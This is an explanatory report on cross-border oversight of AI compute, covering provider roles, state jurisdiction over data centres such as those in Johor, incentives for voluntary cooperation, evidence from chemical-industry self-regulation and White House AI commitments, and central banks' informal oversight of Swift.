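# Oversight of AI compute across borders, and whether foreign providers' voluntary cooperation can replace legal powers

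## What is AI compute, and which governments have power over it?

AI compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence models. It comes from specialised chips in data centres, which are buildings with the electricity, cooling and network connections the chips need. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, takes more compute to train than any other kind. The chips' owners can see who is using them and can cut a user off, so proposals for overseeing frontier AI now involve these owners as well as the developers.

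A government can give orders to an owner of AI compute if it has jurisdiction over that owner, for example because the data centre is on its territory or the company is headquartered there. Most governments have no such jurisdiction over the companies that matter. It is unclear whether they can still obtain cooperation through voluntary arrangements, which a company may decline or leave without a legal penalty. The answer depends first on what compute is, who owns it and who already has power over it.

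### Why frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips

A developer trains a model by running huge quantities of text, images or code through it and, after each batch, slightly adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its output. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Each such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP. AI chips, also called accelerators, do many of these operations at once.

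Even so, one chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 7,900 years to complete a hypothetical training run of 10^26 FLOP. Thirty thousand such chips would finish it in a little over three months. They would have to exchange results constantly, because each step of the training builds on the one before, and slow connections would leave most of the chips waiting. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes frontier training as work for clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators at a single site.

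That last condition may be loosening. A US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips counts "linked data centers" that share a workload as one site. The number of chips needed remains large either way. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) discusses a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. He considers that enough to refine an existing frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. The Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 chips.

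These quantities make compute attractive to regulators. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset in minutes and leave little trace, but a hall of 30,000 chips is hard to hide. Its owner can lock people out, and an inspector can count what is inside. Heim and colleagues add that only a few companies make or operate the most advanced hardware, so a regulator has few to oversee.

### Who owns the chips, and what it means to rent them

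A compute provider is a company that owns or operates AI chips and lets others use them. The largest are general cloud companies, known as hyperscalers. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud lead the market, followed by Alibaba and Tencent. Smaller firms called neoclouds specialise in AI chips. Some developers, such as Meta, run their own data centres, while others have close ties to one or two cloud companies. Heim and colleagues also count a company that supplies compute only to itself. Otherwise, a large technology firm could escape oversight by calling its training runs internal business.

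A customer who rents compute gets remote access to chips that stay where they are. The customer logs in over a network, loads its own software and data, and pays for the time or reserves capacity in advance. In Southeast Asia, according to Tan, Chinese customers have signed reservations of five to seven years. The provider keeps the hardware running and generally does not look at what the customer does with it, although it has the technical means to. Buying access to a finished model through a website is a different service, in which the customer has no control over the hardware.

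The provider may rent its data centre space from another company. In this arrangement, called colocation, the landlord supplies the building, power, cooling and connectivity, and the tenant brings in the machines. Three companies can therefore share a single hall, and more than one of them could be said to "run" the data centre.

Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, shows how these roles can fall in different countries. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 only under strict limits. Developers went across the border for cheaper land and electricity, and by June 2026 industry estimates in Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* put Johor's data-centre pipeline at 5.7 gigawatts, against 1.6 for Singapore. Suppose a Singapore company owns a data centre in Johor filled with US-designed chips, and a Chinese developer rents the chips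 to train a model that it sells in the European Union.

The example is invented, but a similar case has been reported. In November 2026 the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Singapore neocloud called Megaspeed, had operated Nvidia chips in Johor on behalf of Alibaba. According to a summary of the investigation, *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, Alibaba would promise to become a customer, Megaspeed would use the promise to raise money and buy chips, and a landlord such as the Malaysian company YTL would host them. Alibaba could then access the chips through cables running from Malaysia to Singapore and on to China.

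YTL called the reports "completely untrue" and said it supplied only space, power, cooling and connectivity, according to Malaysiakini's *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China*. Megaspeed has denied helping anyone get round US export controls. Whatever investigators conclude, the division of labour YTL describes is real, since a company can own the building and have no part in the computing.

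### Four roles for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for compute providers as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, similar to the intermediary role banks play in fighting money laundering.

Compute providers can protect models and data against theft and sabotage with guards and locks, up-to-date firmware, firewalls, and barriers between different customers' work. Many already do this because customers expect it. Heim and colleagues think the usual measures, with some effort from the customer, are probably enough to stop opportunistic attackers, but not well-resourced and persistent experts.

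Record keeping would require even less change. Providers already log who used which machines and for how long in order to bill customers. If they kept these records in an orderly form, investigators could trace a model that caused damage back to the company that trained it.

Verification means that the provider checks what customers tell it. Identity is the easiest part to verify, using know-your-customer checks on who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Heim and colleagues also expect providers could distinguish a large training run from other work and estimate its total FLOP, using technical data they already collect. Without opening the customer's code and files, providers could not tell which data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. "Confidential computing", a family of techniques that might let a customer prove one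 fact about its work without revealing anything else, could eventually reduce the need for that access.

The last role is enforcement, because a provider can refuse, slow down or withdraw compute. Closing an account is routine, but providers today cannot pick out one dangerous model among a customer's programs and disable only that model without inspecting the customer's code and data.

In the Johor example, the Singapore company could attempt all four. A company that was only the landlord could guard the doors and cut the power, but would know little about the computing. Even the Singapore company might see only a modest job if the Chinese developer split its work among several providers, so verification depends on providers reporting in a common format to someone who can add up the parts. Heim and colleagues base their assessment on the tools providers have, not on a trial against a customer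 trying to hide, and they list evasion among the unsolved problems.

Heim and colleagues also treat reporting to a government as separate from the four roles. For a foreign government, reporting is decisive, because a provider can keep perfect records and show them to nobody. The precedents they cite are airlines that check passengers and banks that check account holders, both of which act under statutes. Cloud providers would also have acted under statute in their main case study, US Executive Order 14110. The order set out to make providers identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models, but the next administration revoked it.

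Providers can do some of the work without a statute, however. They have commercial reasons to protect their systems, and they can set conditions on AI development in their terms of service and exclude customers who break them. Heim and colleagues explicitly leave open how the scheme would work across borders, especially its legal side.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

International law distinguishes two kinds of state authority. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make rules for conduct, sometimes including conduct abroad. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to inspect, seize or punish. Enforcement on foreign soil normally needs the consent of the host state, where the data centre stands. The Permanent Court of International Justice drew this distinction in the *Lotus* case of 1927. The court left states considerable freedom to legislate about events abroad, but forbade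 them to exercise power on another state's territory without a rule that allows it.

A state needs some connection with a matter to make rules about it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, set out the main connections as they apply to data centres. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens within its borders. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they operate. The home state, where a provider or its parent has its seat, can therefore make rules for that provider's data centres abroad. Under the effects principle, a state may regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. Richardson and colleagues treat this as part of the territorial principle, while many lawyers list it separately.

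Chips add another connection, which doesn't fit neatly under any of these headings. The United States attaches conditions to advanced American-designed chips and says those conditions still apply after export. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, includes this connection by examining a country's position on three levels: how much AI compute is on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips.

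States can make rules for conduct abroad more easily than they can enforce them, but they can enforce them indirectly. A state whose officials are not allowed to enter a foreign data centre can still act against anything the company has within its own borders, such as a bank account, a subsidiary, a supplier or a group of paying customers. The rule's effectiveness depends largely on how much of this the company stands to lose.

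### What 775 data centres outside the United States reveal

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often a foreign government might have power over a data centre through the company that operates it. In the second and third quarters of 2024, they searched for projects in 193 countries, first by putting one standard question to an AI search tool and then by checking news reports and industry databases by hand. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, representing about $360 billion in existing and planned investment. They recorded each operator's nationality where they could find it. Few projects publish how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a rough proxy for compute.

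| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% |
| Company from another country | 12% | close to 0% |
| No operator found | 53% | 36% |

US companies operate fewer than one in five projects, but those projects account for almost half (48%) of the investment. Among projects that reportedly serve AI, their share of investment rises to 56%. Richardson and colleagues combine the 48% figure with an estimate by Synergy Research Group that 54% of the world's compute capacity is in the United States. By this calculation, the US government could make a legal claim, based on either the compute's location or its operator, to about 76% of the total (54% plus 48% of the remaining 46%).

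The data are less reliable than such precise figures suggest. More than a third of the investment has no known operator, so the American share within the sample could be between 48% and 84%. There is little public information on Chinese projects, which probably makes the estimate of US reach too high. The wording of the search question, which covered "sovereign" projects and partnerships with large companies, may have favoured some kinds of data centre over others. The sample also ends in 2024, before much of the recent building in places like Johor.

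The percentage also depends on how an operator is defined. A company counted if it ran the facility or sold cloud services, and the list of presumed US operators includes Equinix, which mainly rents out space for other companies' machines. As Johor shows, a government has less power over the computing if the landlord is from its country than if the chip owner is. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but no plausible correction would remove the large American presence.

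A claim of this sort also falls well short of control. The host state, the operator's home state and the state whose citizens' data is held there may all assert authority over the same data center. Richardson and colleagues write that which state prevails depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states. They expect that the United States would have to negotiate many of its claims with host governments, as it has done over its CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data from American companies wherever the data is stored. So even the United States, which has the strongest claims of any state, would depend on consent for part of what it wanted.

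### Five governments and one data centre in Johor

Each of the five governments in the Johor example has a different connection, and each can enforce less than it can order. (The EU is not a state, but in this setting it acts like one.)

| Government | Its connection | What it could order | What it could enforce without foreign help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | The data centre stands on its soil | Inspections, records, chip permits, closure | All of these, on the spot |
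| Singapore | The owner is a Singapore company | Disclosure of records, refusal of certain customers | Penalties on the owner in Singapore |
| United States | The chips are of US design | A licence before the developer may use them | A stop to further chips, and penalties on assets and people in its reach |
| China | The developer is a Chinese company | Data from the developer, an end to the rental | Penalties on the developer in China |
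| European Union | The developer sells its model there | Information on the model, conditions for its sale | Fines and exclusion from the EU market |

Malaysia has by far the strongest formal position, because only it can send officials into the data centres, but in practice it has lacked both a suitable law and basic facts. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that if Speedmatrix bought chips for use in its own data centres, he could not see which law would allow him to investigate it. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required permits for the export and transit of advanced US chips, so officials could check whether Speedmatrix had shipped any chips out again, and on 13 November the ministry said it was doing so with customs. The permit requirement did not cover renting out chips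 that stayed in Malaysia. The government plans to introduce a bill on data centres in 2027.

Malaysia's government lacked facts about chip buyers and data centre customers because no rule had required operators to disclose them. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the trade ministry had no details of operators' customers in China, and quotes an analyst who says most operators had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. On 1 December Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", and he had asked Washington for a list, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. The government had every right to enforce, but when the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and its affiliates, The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over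 US-blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia's investment agency prepared to advise operators not to host or serve them.

Singapore has power over the compute through the company that owns it. It can demand accounts from the company and punish the company or its directors at home, but its inspectors would need Malaysia's consent to examine any racks in Johor. If the company operates through a Malaysian subsidiary, as Megaspeed does, Singapore can put pressure only on the parent, because the subsidiary is legally Malaysian.

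Ownership and financing are easier to trace from Singapore and Malaysia than computing is. Reporters used company records there to establish that Speedmatrix had pledged equipment to an Alibaba-owned Singapore firm under a June 2024 agreement (The Straits Times, *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S'pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, 2026). Those records could show who owned or financed the chips, but not what anyone trained on them.

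In the example, the data centre is not on US territory and neither the owner nor the customer is American, so the only US link is the origin of the chips. The US rule of November 2026 still requires a licence when a data centre anywhere gives a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of advanced compute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds it unclear whether the underlying statute supports all of the rule.

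American pressure can affect data centres in Malaysia without US officials being there. After Washington blacklisted Megaspeed, the Singapore-based landlord DayOne told its lenders that it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed unit that had rented 18 megawatts from it in Malaysia. DayOne had hoped to sell shares in the United States, and it would have to drop every link with Megaspeed to win investors back, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs*. DayOne had enough to lose in the United States that nobody had to order it to end the contracts.

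China can give the developer orders and enforce them, because the developer's staff, offices and main assets are in China. Chinese law, like American law, can oblige a company to hand over data that it keeps abroad. Beijing has also pressed its technology companies to adopt domestic chips, as Tan notes, and it could tell the developer to end the Johor rental. It could not make the Singapore owner continue the service unless the owner had business in China to protect.

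Once the developer offers its model to European customers, the EU AI Act lets the EU require information from the developer, wherever it is based, and fine it or keep the model off the market. By then the training run in Johor is over. The Singapore company might do no business in Europe, so the EU would have to ask the developer about the data centre.

Each of the five governments also has access to different information. Malaysia can visit the building, Singapore can read the owner's accounts, the United States can question the chip supplier, China can question the developer, and the EU can examine the finished model. Any of them would need help from another government or from the companies to follow one training run from the purchase of the chips to the sale of the model.

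### A government with none of these holds

Many governments have no large AI data centre on their territory, no significant compute provider or chip designer based there, and a market small enough for a developer to leave without losing much. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers counted 225 public cloud regions, or clusters of large connected data centres, and found AI chips in 132 of them, across 33 countries. Only 24 of those countries had chips suited to training. Most countries therefore have no public cloud region with AI chips, though the count excludes private data centres. Some of the 33 countries have one only because a foreign company chose to build there.

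The sixth government has authority to make rules. If people used the model trained in Johor to attack its hospitals' computers, the effects principle would give it a respectable argument for regulating the companies involved. It could pass a law requiring every compute provider in the world to report large training runs. But it would struggle to enforce that law against the Singapore company, which would have no office in the country to search, no account to freeze, no licence to revoke and no supplier to pressure.

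A government that seems to have none of these forms of leverage may still have some. The provider may have a sales office in the country, or the developer may value its customers there more than the government supposes, and two small markets together are harder to abandon than one. The government may also ask Malaysia or Singapore to use their powers on its behalf, if they have suitable laws and are willing to use them. If they don't, it can write to the Singapore company and ask it to do voluntarily what Heim and colleagues want the law to require of providers: tighten security, keep records of large training runs, check who the Chinese developer is and how much compute it uses, and cut it off if the answers are alarming. The company may well have promised its customer confidentiality. It could agree, refuse or not reply, and the sixth government could not penalise it.

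## Why would a provider cooperate with a regulator that cannot compel it?

A provider that cooperates with a regulator that cannot compel it presumably hopes to gain something or avoid something worse. How strong that incentive must be depends on the provider and the request, since describing its security measures is a much smaller favour than naming a customer.

### What a provider can gain

The most obvious reason to cooperate is to protect sales. A provider with customers in the regulator's country has reason to stay on good terms with the government there, even if no law requires it to cooperate. Those customers may dislike a supplier that is in a dispute with the authorities, and the provider may later want permits for a data centre. Investors can matter as much as customers. DayOne, for example, dropped Speedmatrix to win back American investors. A provider with no customers or investors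 in the country lacks these incentives.

Governments also buy cloud services. A ministry can make record keeping and customer checks a condition of its contracts. A provider that dislikes the condition can decline to bid, but once it signs, the ministry can enforce the terms as any other buyer could. The government's influence over providers depends on how much it buys.

A bad reputation tends to affect a whole industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the US chemical industry lost the public's trust in the 1980s, above all after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone. In 1989 the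 industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a common code of conduct. Nash compared US trade associations and found environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government distrusted or thought unsafe. Companies with well-known names were also more likely to join Responsible Care. A small AI cloud provider that sells only to developers has little public reputation to protect.

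A regulator can offer information in return for cooperation, such as warnings about stolen accounts or customers acting as fronts for someone else. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute offers developers expert testing of their models. Warnings are useful only if the government knows things the provider does not, and a small state with no AI industry may not have such information.

The provider's home state may also press it to cooperate. If Singapore's government asked the Singapore company to answer another government's letters, the company would have to consider its licence, its taxes and its future permits. Swift, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, deals with foreign central banks through an arrangement led by the National Bank of Belgium. But a home state can also tell its company not to answer.

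Finally, a company may cooperate to forestall a law. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) studied environmental self-regulation by European industry and concluded that the threat of legislation prompted companies to take part. The "shadow of hierarchy" is the threat that the state could regulate if industry does not regulate itself. It works only if the law would hurt the company. The European Union can credibly threaten a cloud company with large European sales, but the same threat from the sixth government in the Johor example would not worry the Singapore company.

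Free riding also weakens this motive. If one company's good behaviour persuades a government not to legislate, its competitors escape the law as well, so each company would rather leave the effort to the others. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists free riding among the main obstacles to self-regulation. The problem is smaller for large companies. King and Lenox argue that a company like Du Pont had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that acting was worthwhile even if others did nothing. Something similar may be true of the largest cloud companies. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) reports that Microsoft itself proposed customer checks for AI. A company that can easily afford such checks might even prefer a law, because a law would bind its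 smaller rivals too.

### What cooperation costs

A provider's main expense is showing its compute records to someone else. Keeping them costs little, because its bills already hold most of the information needed. Egan and Heim point out that providers can convert the chip-hours they charge for into total operations. For example, a customer who rents 10,000 chips for 100 days is billed for 24 million chip-hours. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run comes to about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

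Customers expect confidentiality because the size and timing of a training run would interest any competitor. A provider that has promised it in writing, as most operators in Malaysia reportedly have, can face a claim for damages if it breaks the agreement. Contracts commonly make an exception for disclosure that the law requires, but this doesn't cover answering a voluntary request, so in this respect cooperating voluntarily is riskier than obeying a legal order.

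Privacy law also limits cooperation. A company's total compute use is not personal data, but the names of its account holders and engineers are, and the EU's data protection rules restrict what a provider may do with them. Egan and Heim think that oversight based on usage totals would not require any further loss of privacy. They are more concerned about competition law, because providers would need to share information to detect a training run split among them. They want the US government to publish guidance on when antitrust law allows such sharing.

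A provider's home state may forbid disclosure. China's Data Security Law of 2021, for example, bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It is arguable whether a foreign AI regulator is such a body, but a cautious provider would assume that it is and not share the data without approval.

A provider that cooperates may also lose customers. Heim and colleagues warn that legal duties could push AI work to jurisdictions with weaker oversight and cause American providers to lose business abroad, including from foreign public bodies. Such duties at least bind every provider within one country. Under a voluntary arrangement, a customer who objects to questions can switch to a provider in the same country that doesn't ask them, and the customers most likely to switch are those the regulator most wants to know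 about.

### The choice as an inequality

A provider that cared only about money would cooperate if

B + p × S > C + D

where B is the benefit of cooperating, p is the chance that a refusal will later bring a sanction, S is the size of that sanction, C is the cost of complying (staff, records, checks) and D is the cost of disclosing (lost customers, legal claims). Only a sanction that cooperation would have avoided counts towards p. A later law that burdened every provider alike would give no one a reason to cooperate now.

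The following figures are invented. They describe a large cloud company with $3 billion of annual sales in the regulator's country and a small AI cloud with no sales there. All figures except the percentages are in millions of dollars and cover the same few years.

| | Large cloud company | Small AI cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of cooperating (B) | 12 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a later sanction (p) | 5% | 5% |
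| Size of the sanction (S) | 600 | 1 |
| Expected sanction (p × S) | 30 | 0.05 |
| Cost of complying (C) | 5 | 1 |
| Cost of disclosing (D) | 15 | 8 |
| B + p × S against C + D | 42 against 20 | 0.25 against 9 |
| Decision | Cooperates | Declines |

If the small company discloses, it has a 10% chance of losing a customer worth $80 million in profit. A small AI cloud may depend on one or two such customers, so even a slight risk of offending one is serious.

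The large company cooperates mainly because it might be sanctioned later if it refuses. With no chance of a sanction, it would decline, because cooperating would bring $12 million in benefits and cost $20 million. A chance above about 1.3% is enough to make it cooperate. The small company would decline even if a sanction were certain, because cooperating would then be worth $1.2 million to it and cost $9 million. At a 5% chance, the sanction would have to exceed $176 million to change its decision, and this regulator cannot impose one that large.

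The large company would also refuse some requests. Suppose one of its best customers is training a model in secret, and revealing this would cost the company $60 million instead of $15 million. Its total costs would then be $65 million against gains of $42 million, so it would decline that request while continuing to grant the others. A regulator might therefore have a signed arrangement and regular meetings with a provider and still not receive a record it needs.

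No company will publish its values for B or D, and managers do not always decide by calculation. King and Lenox acknowledge that some companies joined Responsible Care simply because others had.

### Who stays out, and who joins for cover

Providers have the most to lose from disclosure when their records contain something a customer or a government would object to. A provider whose chips run weather forecasts and customer-service chatbots risks little by sharing its records. This implies that the providers with the most to hide are the least likely to cooperate, and that a regulator relying on volunteers will mostly see records that raise no concern. Egan and Heim similarly thought that the voluntary pledges seven leading US AI companies made in 2023 were unlikely to change the behaviour of the wider industry.

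Evidence from the chemical industry seems at first to contradict this. King and Lenox found that companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they had higher emissions than others of their size and line of business, or if they were in a more polluting branch of the industry. The same pattern appeared in the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) found that plants with larger total emissions were more likely to commit to the programme.

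D is probably the explanation, because joining either programme revealed almost nothing. US law already required both members and non-members to report their toxic emissions to a public register. Members of Responsible Care assessed their own progress on the code and sent the results to the trade association, with no outside check. Membership therefore required little of a heavy polluter, and after an accident the company could point to the code as proof that it had not been negligent. King and Lenox call the effect a "smoke screen", because good and bad companies now looked alike. They acknowledge another possible explanation for their result, which is that members may have measured their emissions more carefully and so appeared dirtier than they were.

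A company with something to hide has reason to stay out of an arrangement that would expose it, but it can safely join one that would not. A government that invited compute providers to sign a list of principles might therefore get many signatures, including some from the providers it worried about.

### Whether members then behave differently

Responsible Care's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. One code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes" without specifying how much. The association could revoke a membership, but it had never expelled a company for failing to meet the codes.

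King and Lenox tested whether membership made a difference by following 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They took emissions from the public register, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. Each plant's score was how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. They compared how fast the scores of members and non-members improved.

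Members of the programme improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was modest, about a ninth of the standard deviation in companies' yearly improvement, but statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself, in and out of the programme. That comparison relied on less data, because it depends on companies that joined or left after 1990, and membership only grew from 130 to 160. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not speed up its members' improvement.

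Yet the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half in those years, so many members could have truthfully announced large cuts. The programme can't be credited with those cuts, because after 1990 non-members began to improve faster while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

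The 33/50 programme had firmer goals. In 1991 the EPA began writing to chief executives, asking them to help cut national releases of the 17 chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. About 1,300 companies agreed. They had no individual targets and could leave without penalty. In return for their participation, the EPA offered publicity, certificates and a chance to share technical knowledge. It reported reaching the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. But because the baseline was 1988, reductions that companies had made before the EPA first wrote to them also counted towards the goal.

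Researchers still disagree about whether the programme caused any of the decline. Vidovic and Khanna examined 2,034 plants owned by 197 participating companies and found that plants that had made their own commitment to the EPA did not have lower releases than those that had not. Their method removes the influence of the parent company's publicity, but it could miss a real effect if a parent's pledge led all its plants to cut back together. Bi and Madhu Khanna (2012), a different Khanna, also used plant-level records and found that participants reduced releases significantly faster than non-participants, although the effect weakened in some of their analyses. *Inducing pollution prevention adoption* (2017) estimates that participants were 38% more likely to adopt pollution-prevention practices. Participants that adopted them cut releases by 52% compared with plants that neither joined nor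 adopted any, but this figure combines the effect of joining with the effect of the new practices.

So 33/50 may have done some good, and the case for it is stronger than the case for Responsible Care. But the EPA also had extensive legal powers over the same plants, so 33/50 did not test persuasion alone. The EPA described participation as "enforcement neutral" (quoted in Innes and Sam, 2008), meaning that joining would bring no leniency and refusing would bring no extra scrutiny. Plants apparently doubted this, since Vidovic and Khanna cite two studies in which those that had faced more inspections or penalties under the Clean Air Act were more likely to join. A foreign regulator has no inspectors whose scrutiny a compute provider might hope to avoid by cooperating.

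### What AI companies did after promising the White House

The closest evidence on AI companies concerns promises to their own government or, for a few of them, to the government of a major foreign market. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the signatories, but the commitments covered AI models, not chip rental. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how far the companies kept their commitments.

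They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in material that each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The companies averaged 53%, with scores ranging from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

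The scores on sharing information are the most relevant to compute oversight. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with government, which they did by signing memoranda of understanding that gave the institute access to their models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft did not. The inequality would lead us to expect this pattern, because sharing non-public information exposes a company more than joining a forum does.

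The companies also scored poorly on security. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies protected their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The researchers give the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, because they list Palantir at zero in the text but give it full marks in the table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

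These results are weaker evidence of broken promises than they look. A zero means that the researchers found no public proof, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights well without explaining how. Some high scores are just as doubtful. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92% partly because companies whose models produce neither received the points automatically. The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did.

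More than a year after most companies had signed the White House commitments, researchers who read hundreds of documents could not determine whether some of them had complied. The White House had set up no mechanism to monitor the commitments, and many were too vague to check. The companies also made these promises to a government that could have passed laws binding almost all of them.

### Outside checks and expulsion

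Supporters of voluntary programmes can reply that Responsible Care and the White House commitments were badly designed. They can argue that a bad company could no longer use membership to hide its conduct if independent inspectors checked members and those that failed lost their membership. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King similarly writes that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

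The chemical industry accepted the criticism and drew the same lesson. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that by 2002 the industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so they cannot be used to tell whether emissions fell faster among members after these changes.

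Better support comes from nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees, cited by King and Lenox, judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. When persuasion failed, INPO could take its findings to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It did so twice, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The industry also had few companies and little competition, so an operator that accepted inspection did not lose customers to one that refused.

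INPO is good evidence that outside verification works, but rather poor evidence that it can work without legal powers, because the sanction behind it was legal. There is even less evidence that the threat of expulsion is enough by itself. Responsible Care's rules already allowed expulsion, but the association never used it. King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish each other. Expulsion also hurts only if membership is worth having, and a small AI cloud whose customers prize discretion might be glad to leave.

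King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", including state regulators, independent certifiers, the press and campaigning organisations. A government without powers over a provider could at least work with the last three. But outsiders need information. King and Lenox could expose Responsible Care only because US law made every sizeable plant report its emissions, whether or not the plant had joined. No public register lists the world's large training runs, so a certifier would depend on the records of providers that agreed to let it in. It could vouch for those providers, and a government could ask about any others missing from its list, but the list wouldn't show what was running on their chips.

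## What has informal supervision by central banks achieved?

Since the late 1990s, about a dozen central banks, nearly all of them outside Belgium, have overseen Swift, the Belgian messaging cooperative, without legal powers. This arrangement is much older than AI companies' promises to governments. The central banks rely on what they call moral suasion, which means influencing a firm through argument, expectation and reputation instead of legal orders. Swift has largely cooperated. A looser attempt to supervise the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) ended in 1991, when regulators closed the bank for fraud.

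### What Swift does and who owns it

When a customer of a Kenyan bank pays a supplier in Germany, the Kenyan bank has to tell the supplier's bank who is paying whom, how much and in which currency. Swift carries that message in a standard, secure format. The money moves separately, through accounts that banks hold with one another or through a payment system. Swift takes no deposits and settles no payments, so countries' laws for banks and payment systems did not cover it.

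Central banks worry about Swift because so many payment systems depend on its messages. According to the National Bank of Belgium's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2024), Swift carried 11.9 billion messages in 2023 for about 11,800 users in more than 200 countries. Half of its core traffic concerned securities trades, and most of the rest concerned payments. If the network failed for a day, banks around the world would struggle to send instructions, and those waiting for money might be unable to pay others.

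Swift belongs to its users, about 2,335 of which hold shares. Countries whose banks use the network more get more shares and can get more board seats. Many of the central banks that oversee Swift also supervise some of these shareholders at home. They have no power over Swift itself, but they have considerable power over the banks whose executives sit on its board.

### How the lead overseer works

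The G10 central banks formalised their oversight of Swift in 1997, and the European Central Bank also takes part. Swift has its headquarters in Belgium, so the National Bank of Belgium became the lead overseer, which deals with the firm on behalf of the others. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Swift and a separate one with each of the other central banks. The Bank of Japan, for example, has its agreement with the National Bank of Belgium and goes through it for anything it wants from Swift.

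A team at the National Bank of Belgium monitors Swift daily and passes information to the other G10 central banks. Specialists from these banks form a Technical Group, which examines Swift's operations and cyber security. They report to an Oversight Group, where senior officials set priorities and agree on recommendations. An Executive Group takes the recommendations to Swift's board and managers. Since 2012, central banks from other large economies, such as China, India and Brazil, have also discussed the conclusions in a Swift Oversight Forum.

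The overseers judge Swift against five High-Level Expectations, which they developed in 2007:

- **Risk identification and management:** Swift should know what could go wrong and manage it.
- **Information security:** it should protect the data it handles.
- **Reliability and resilience:** its services should stay available and recover quickly after a failure.
- **Technology planning:** it should plan for the whole life of the technology it uses.
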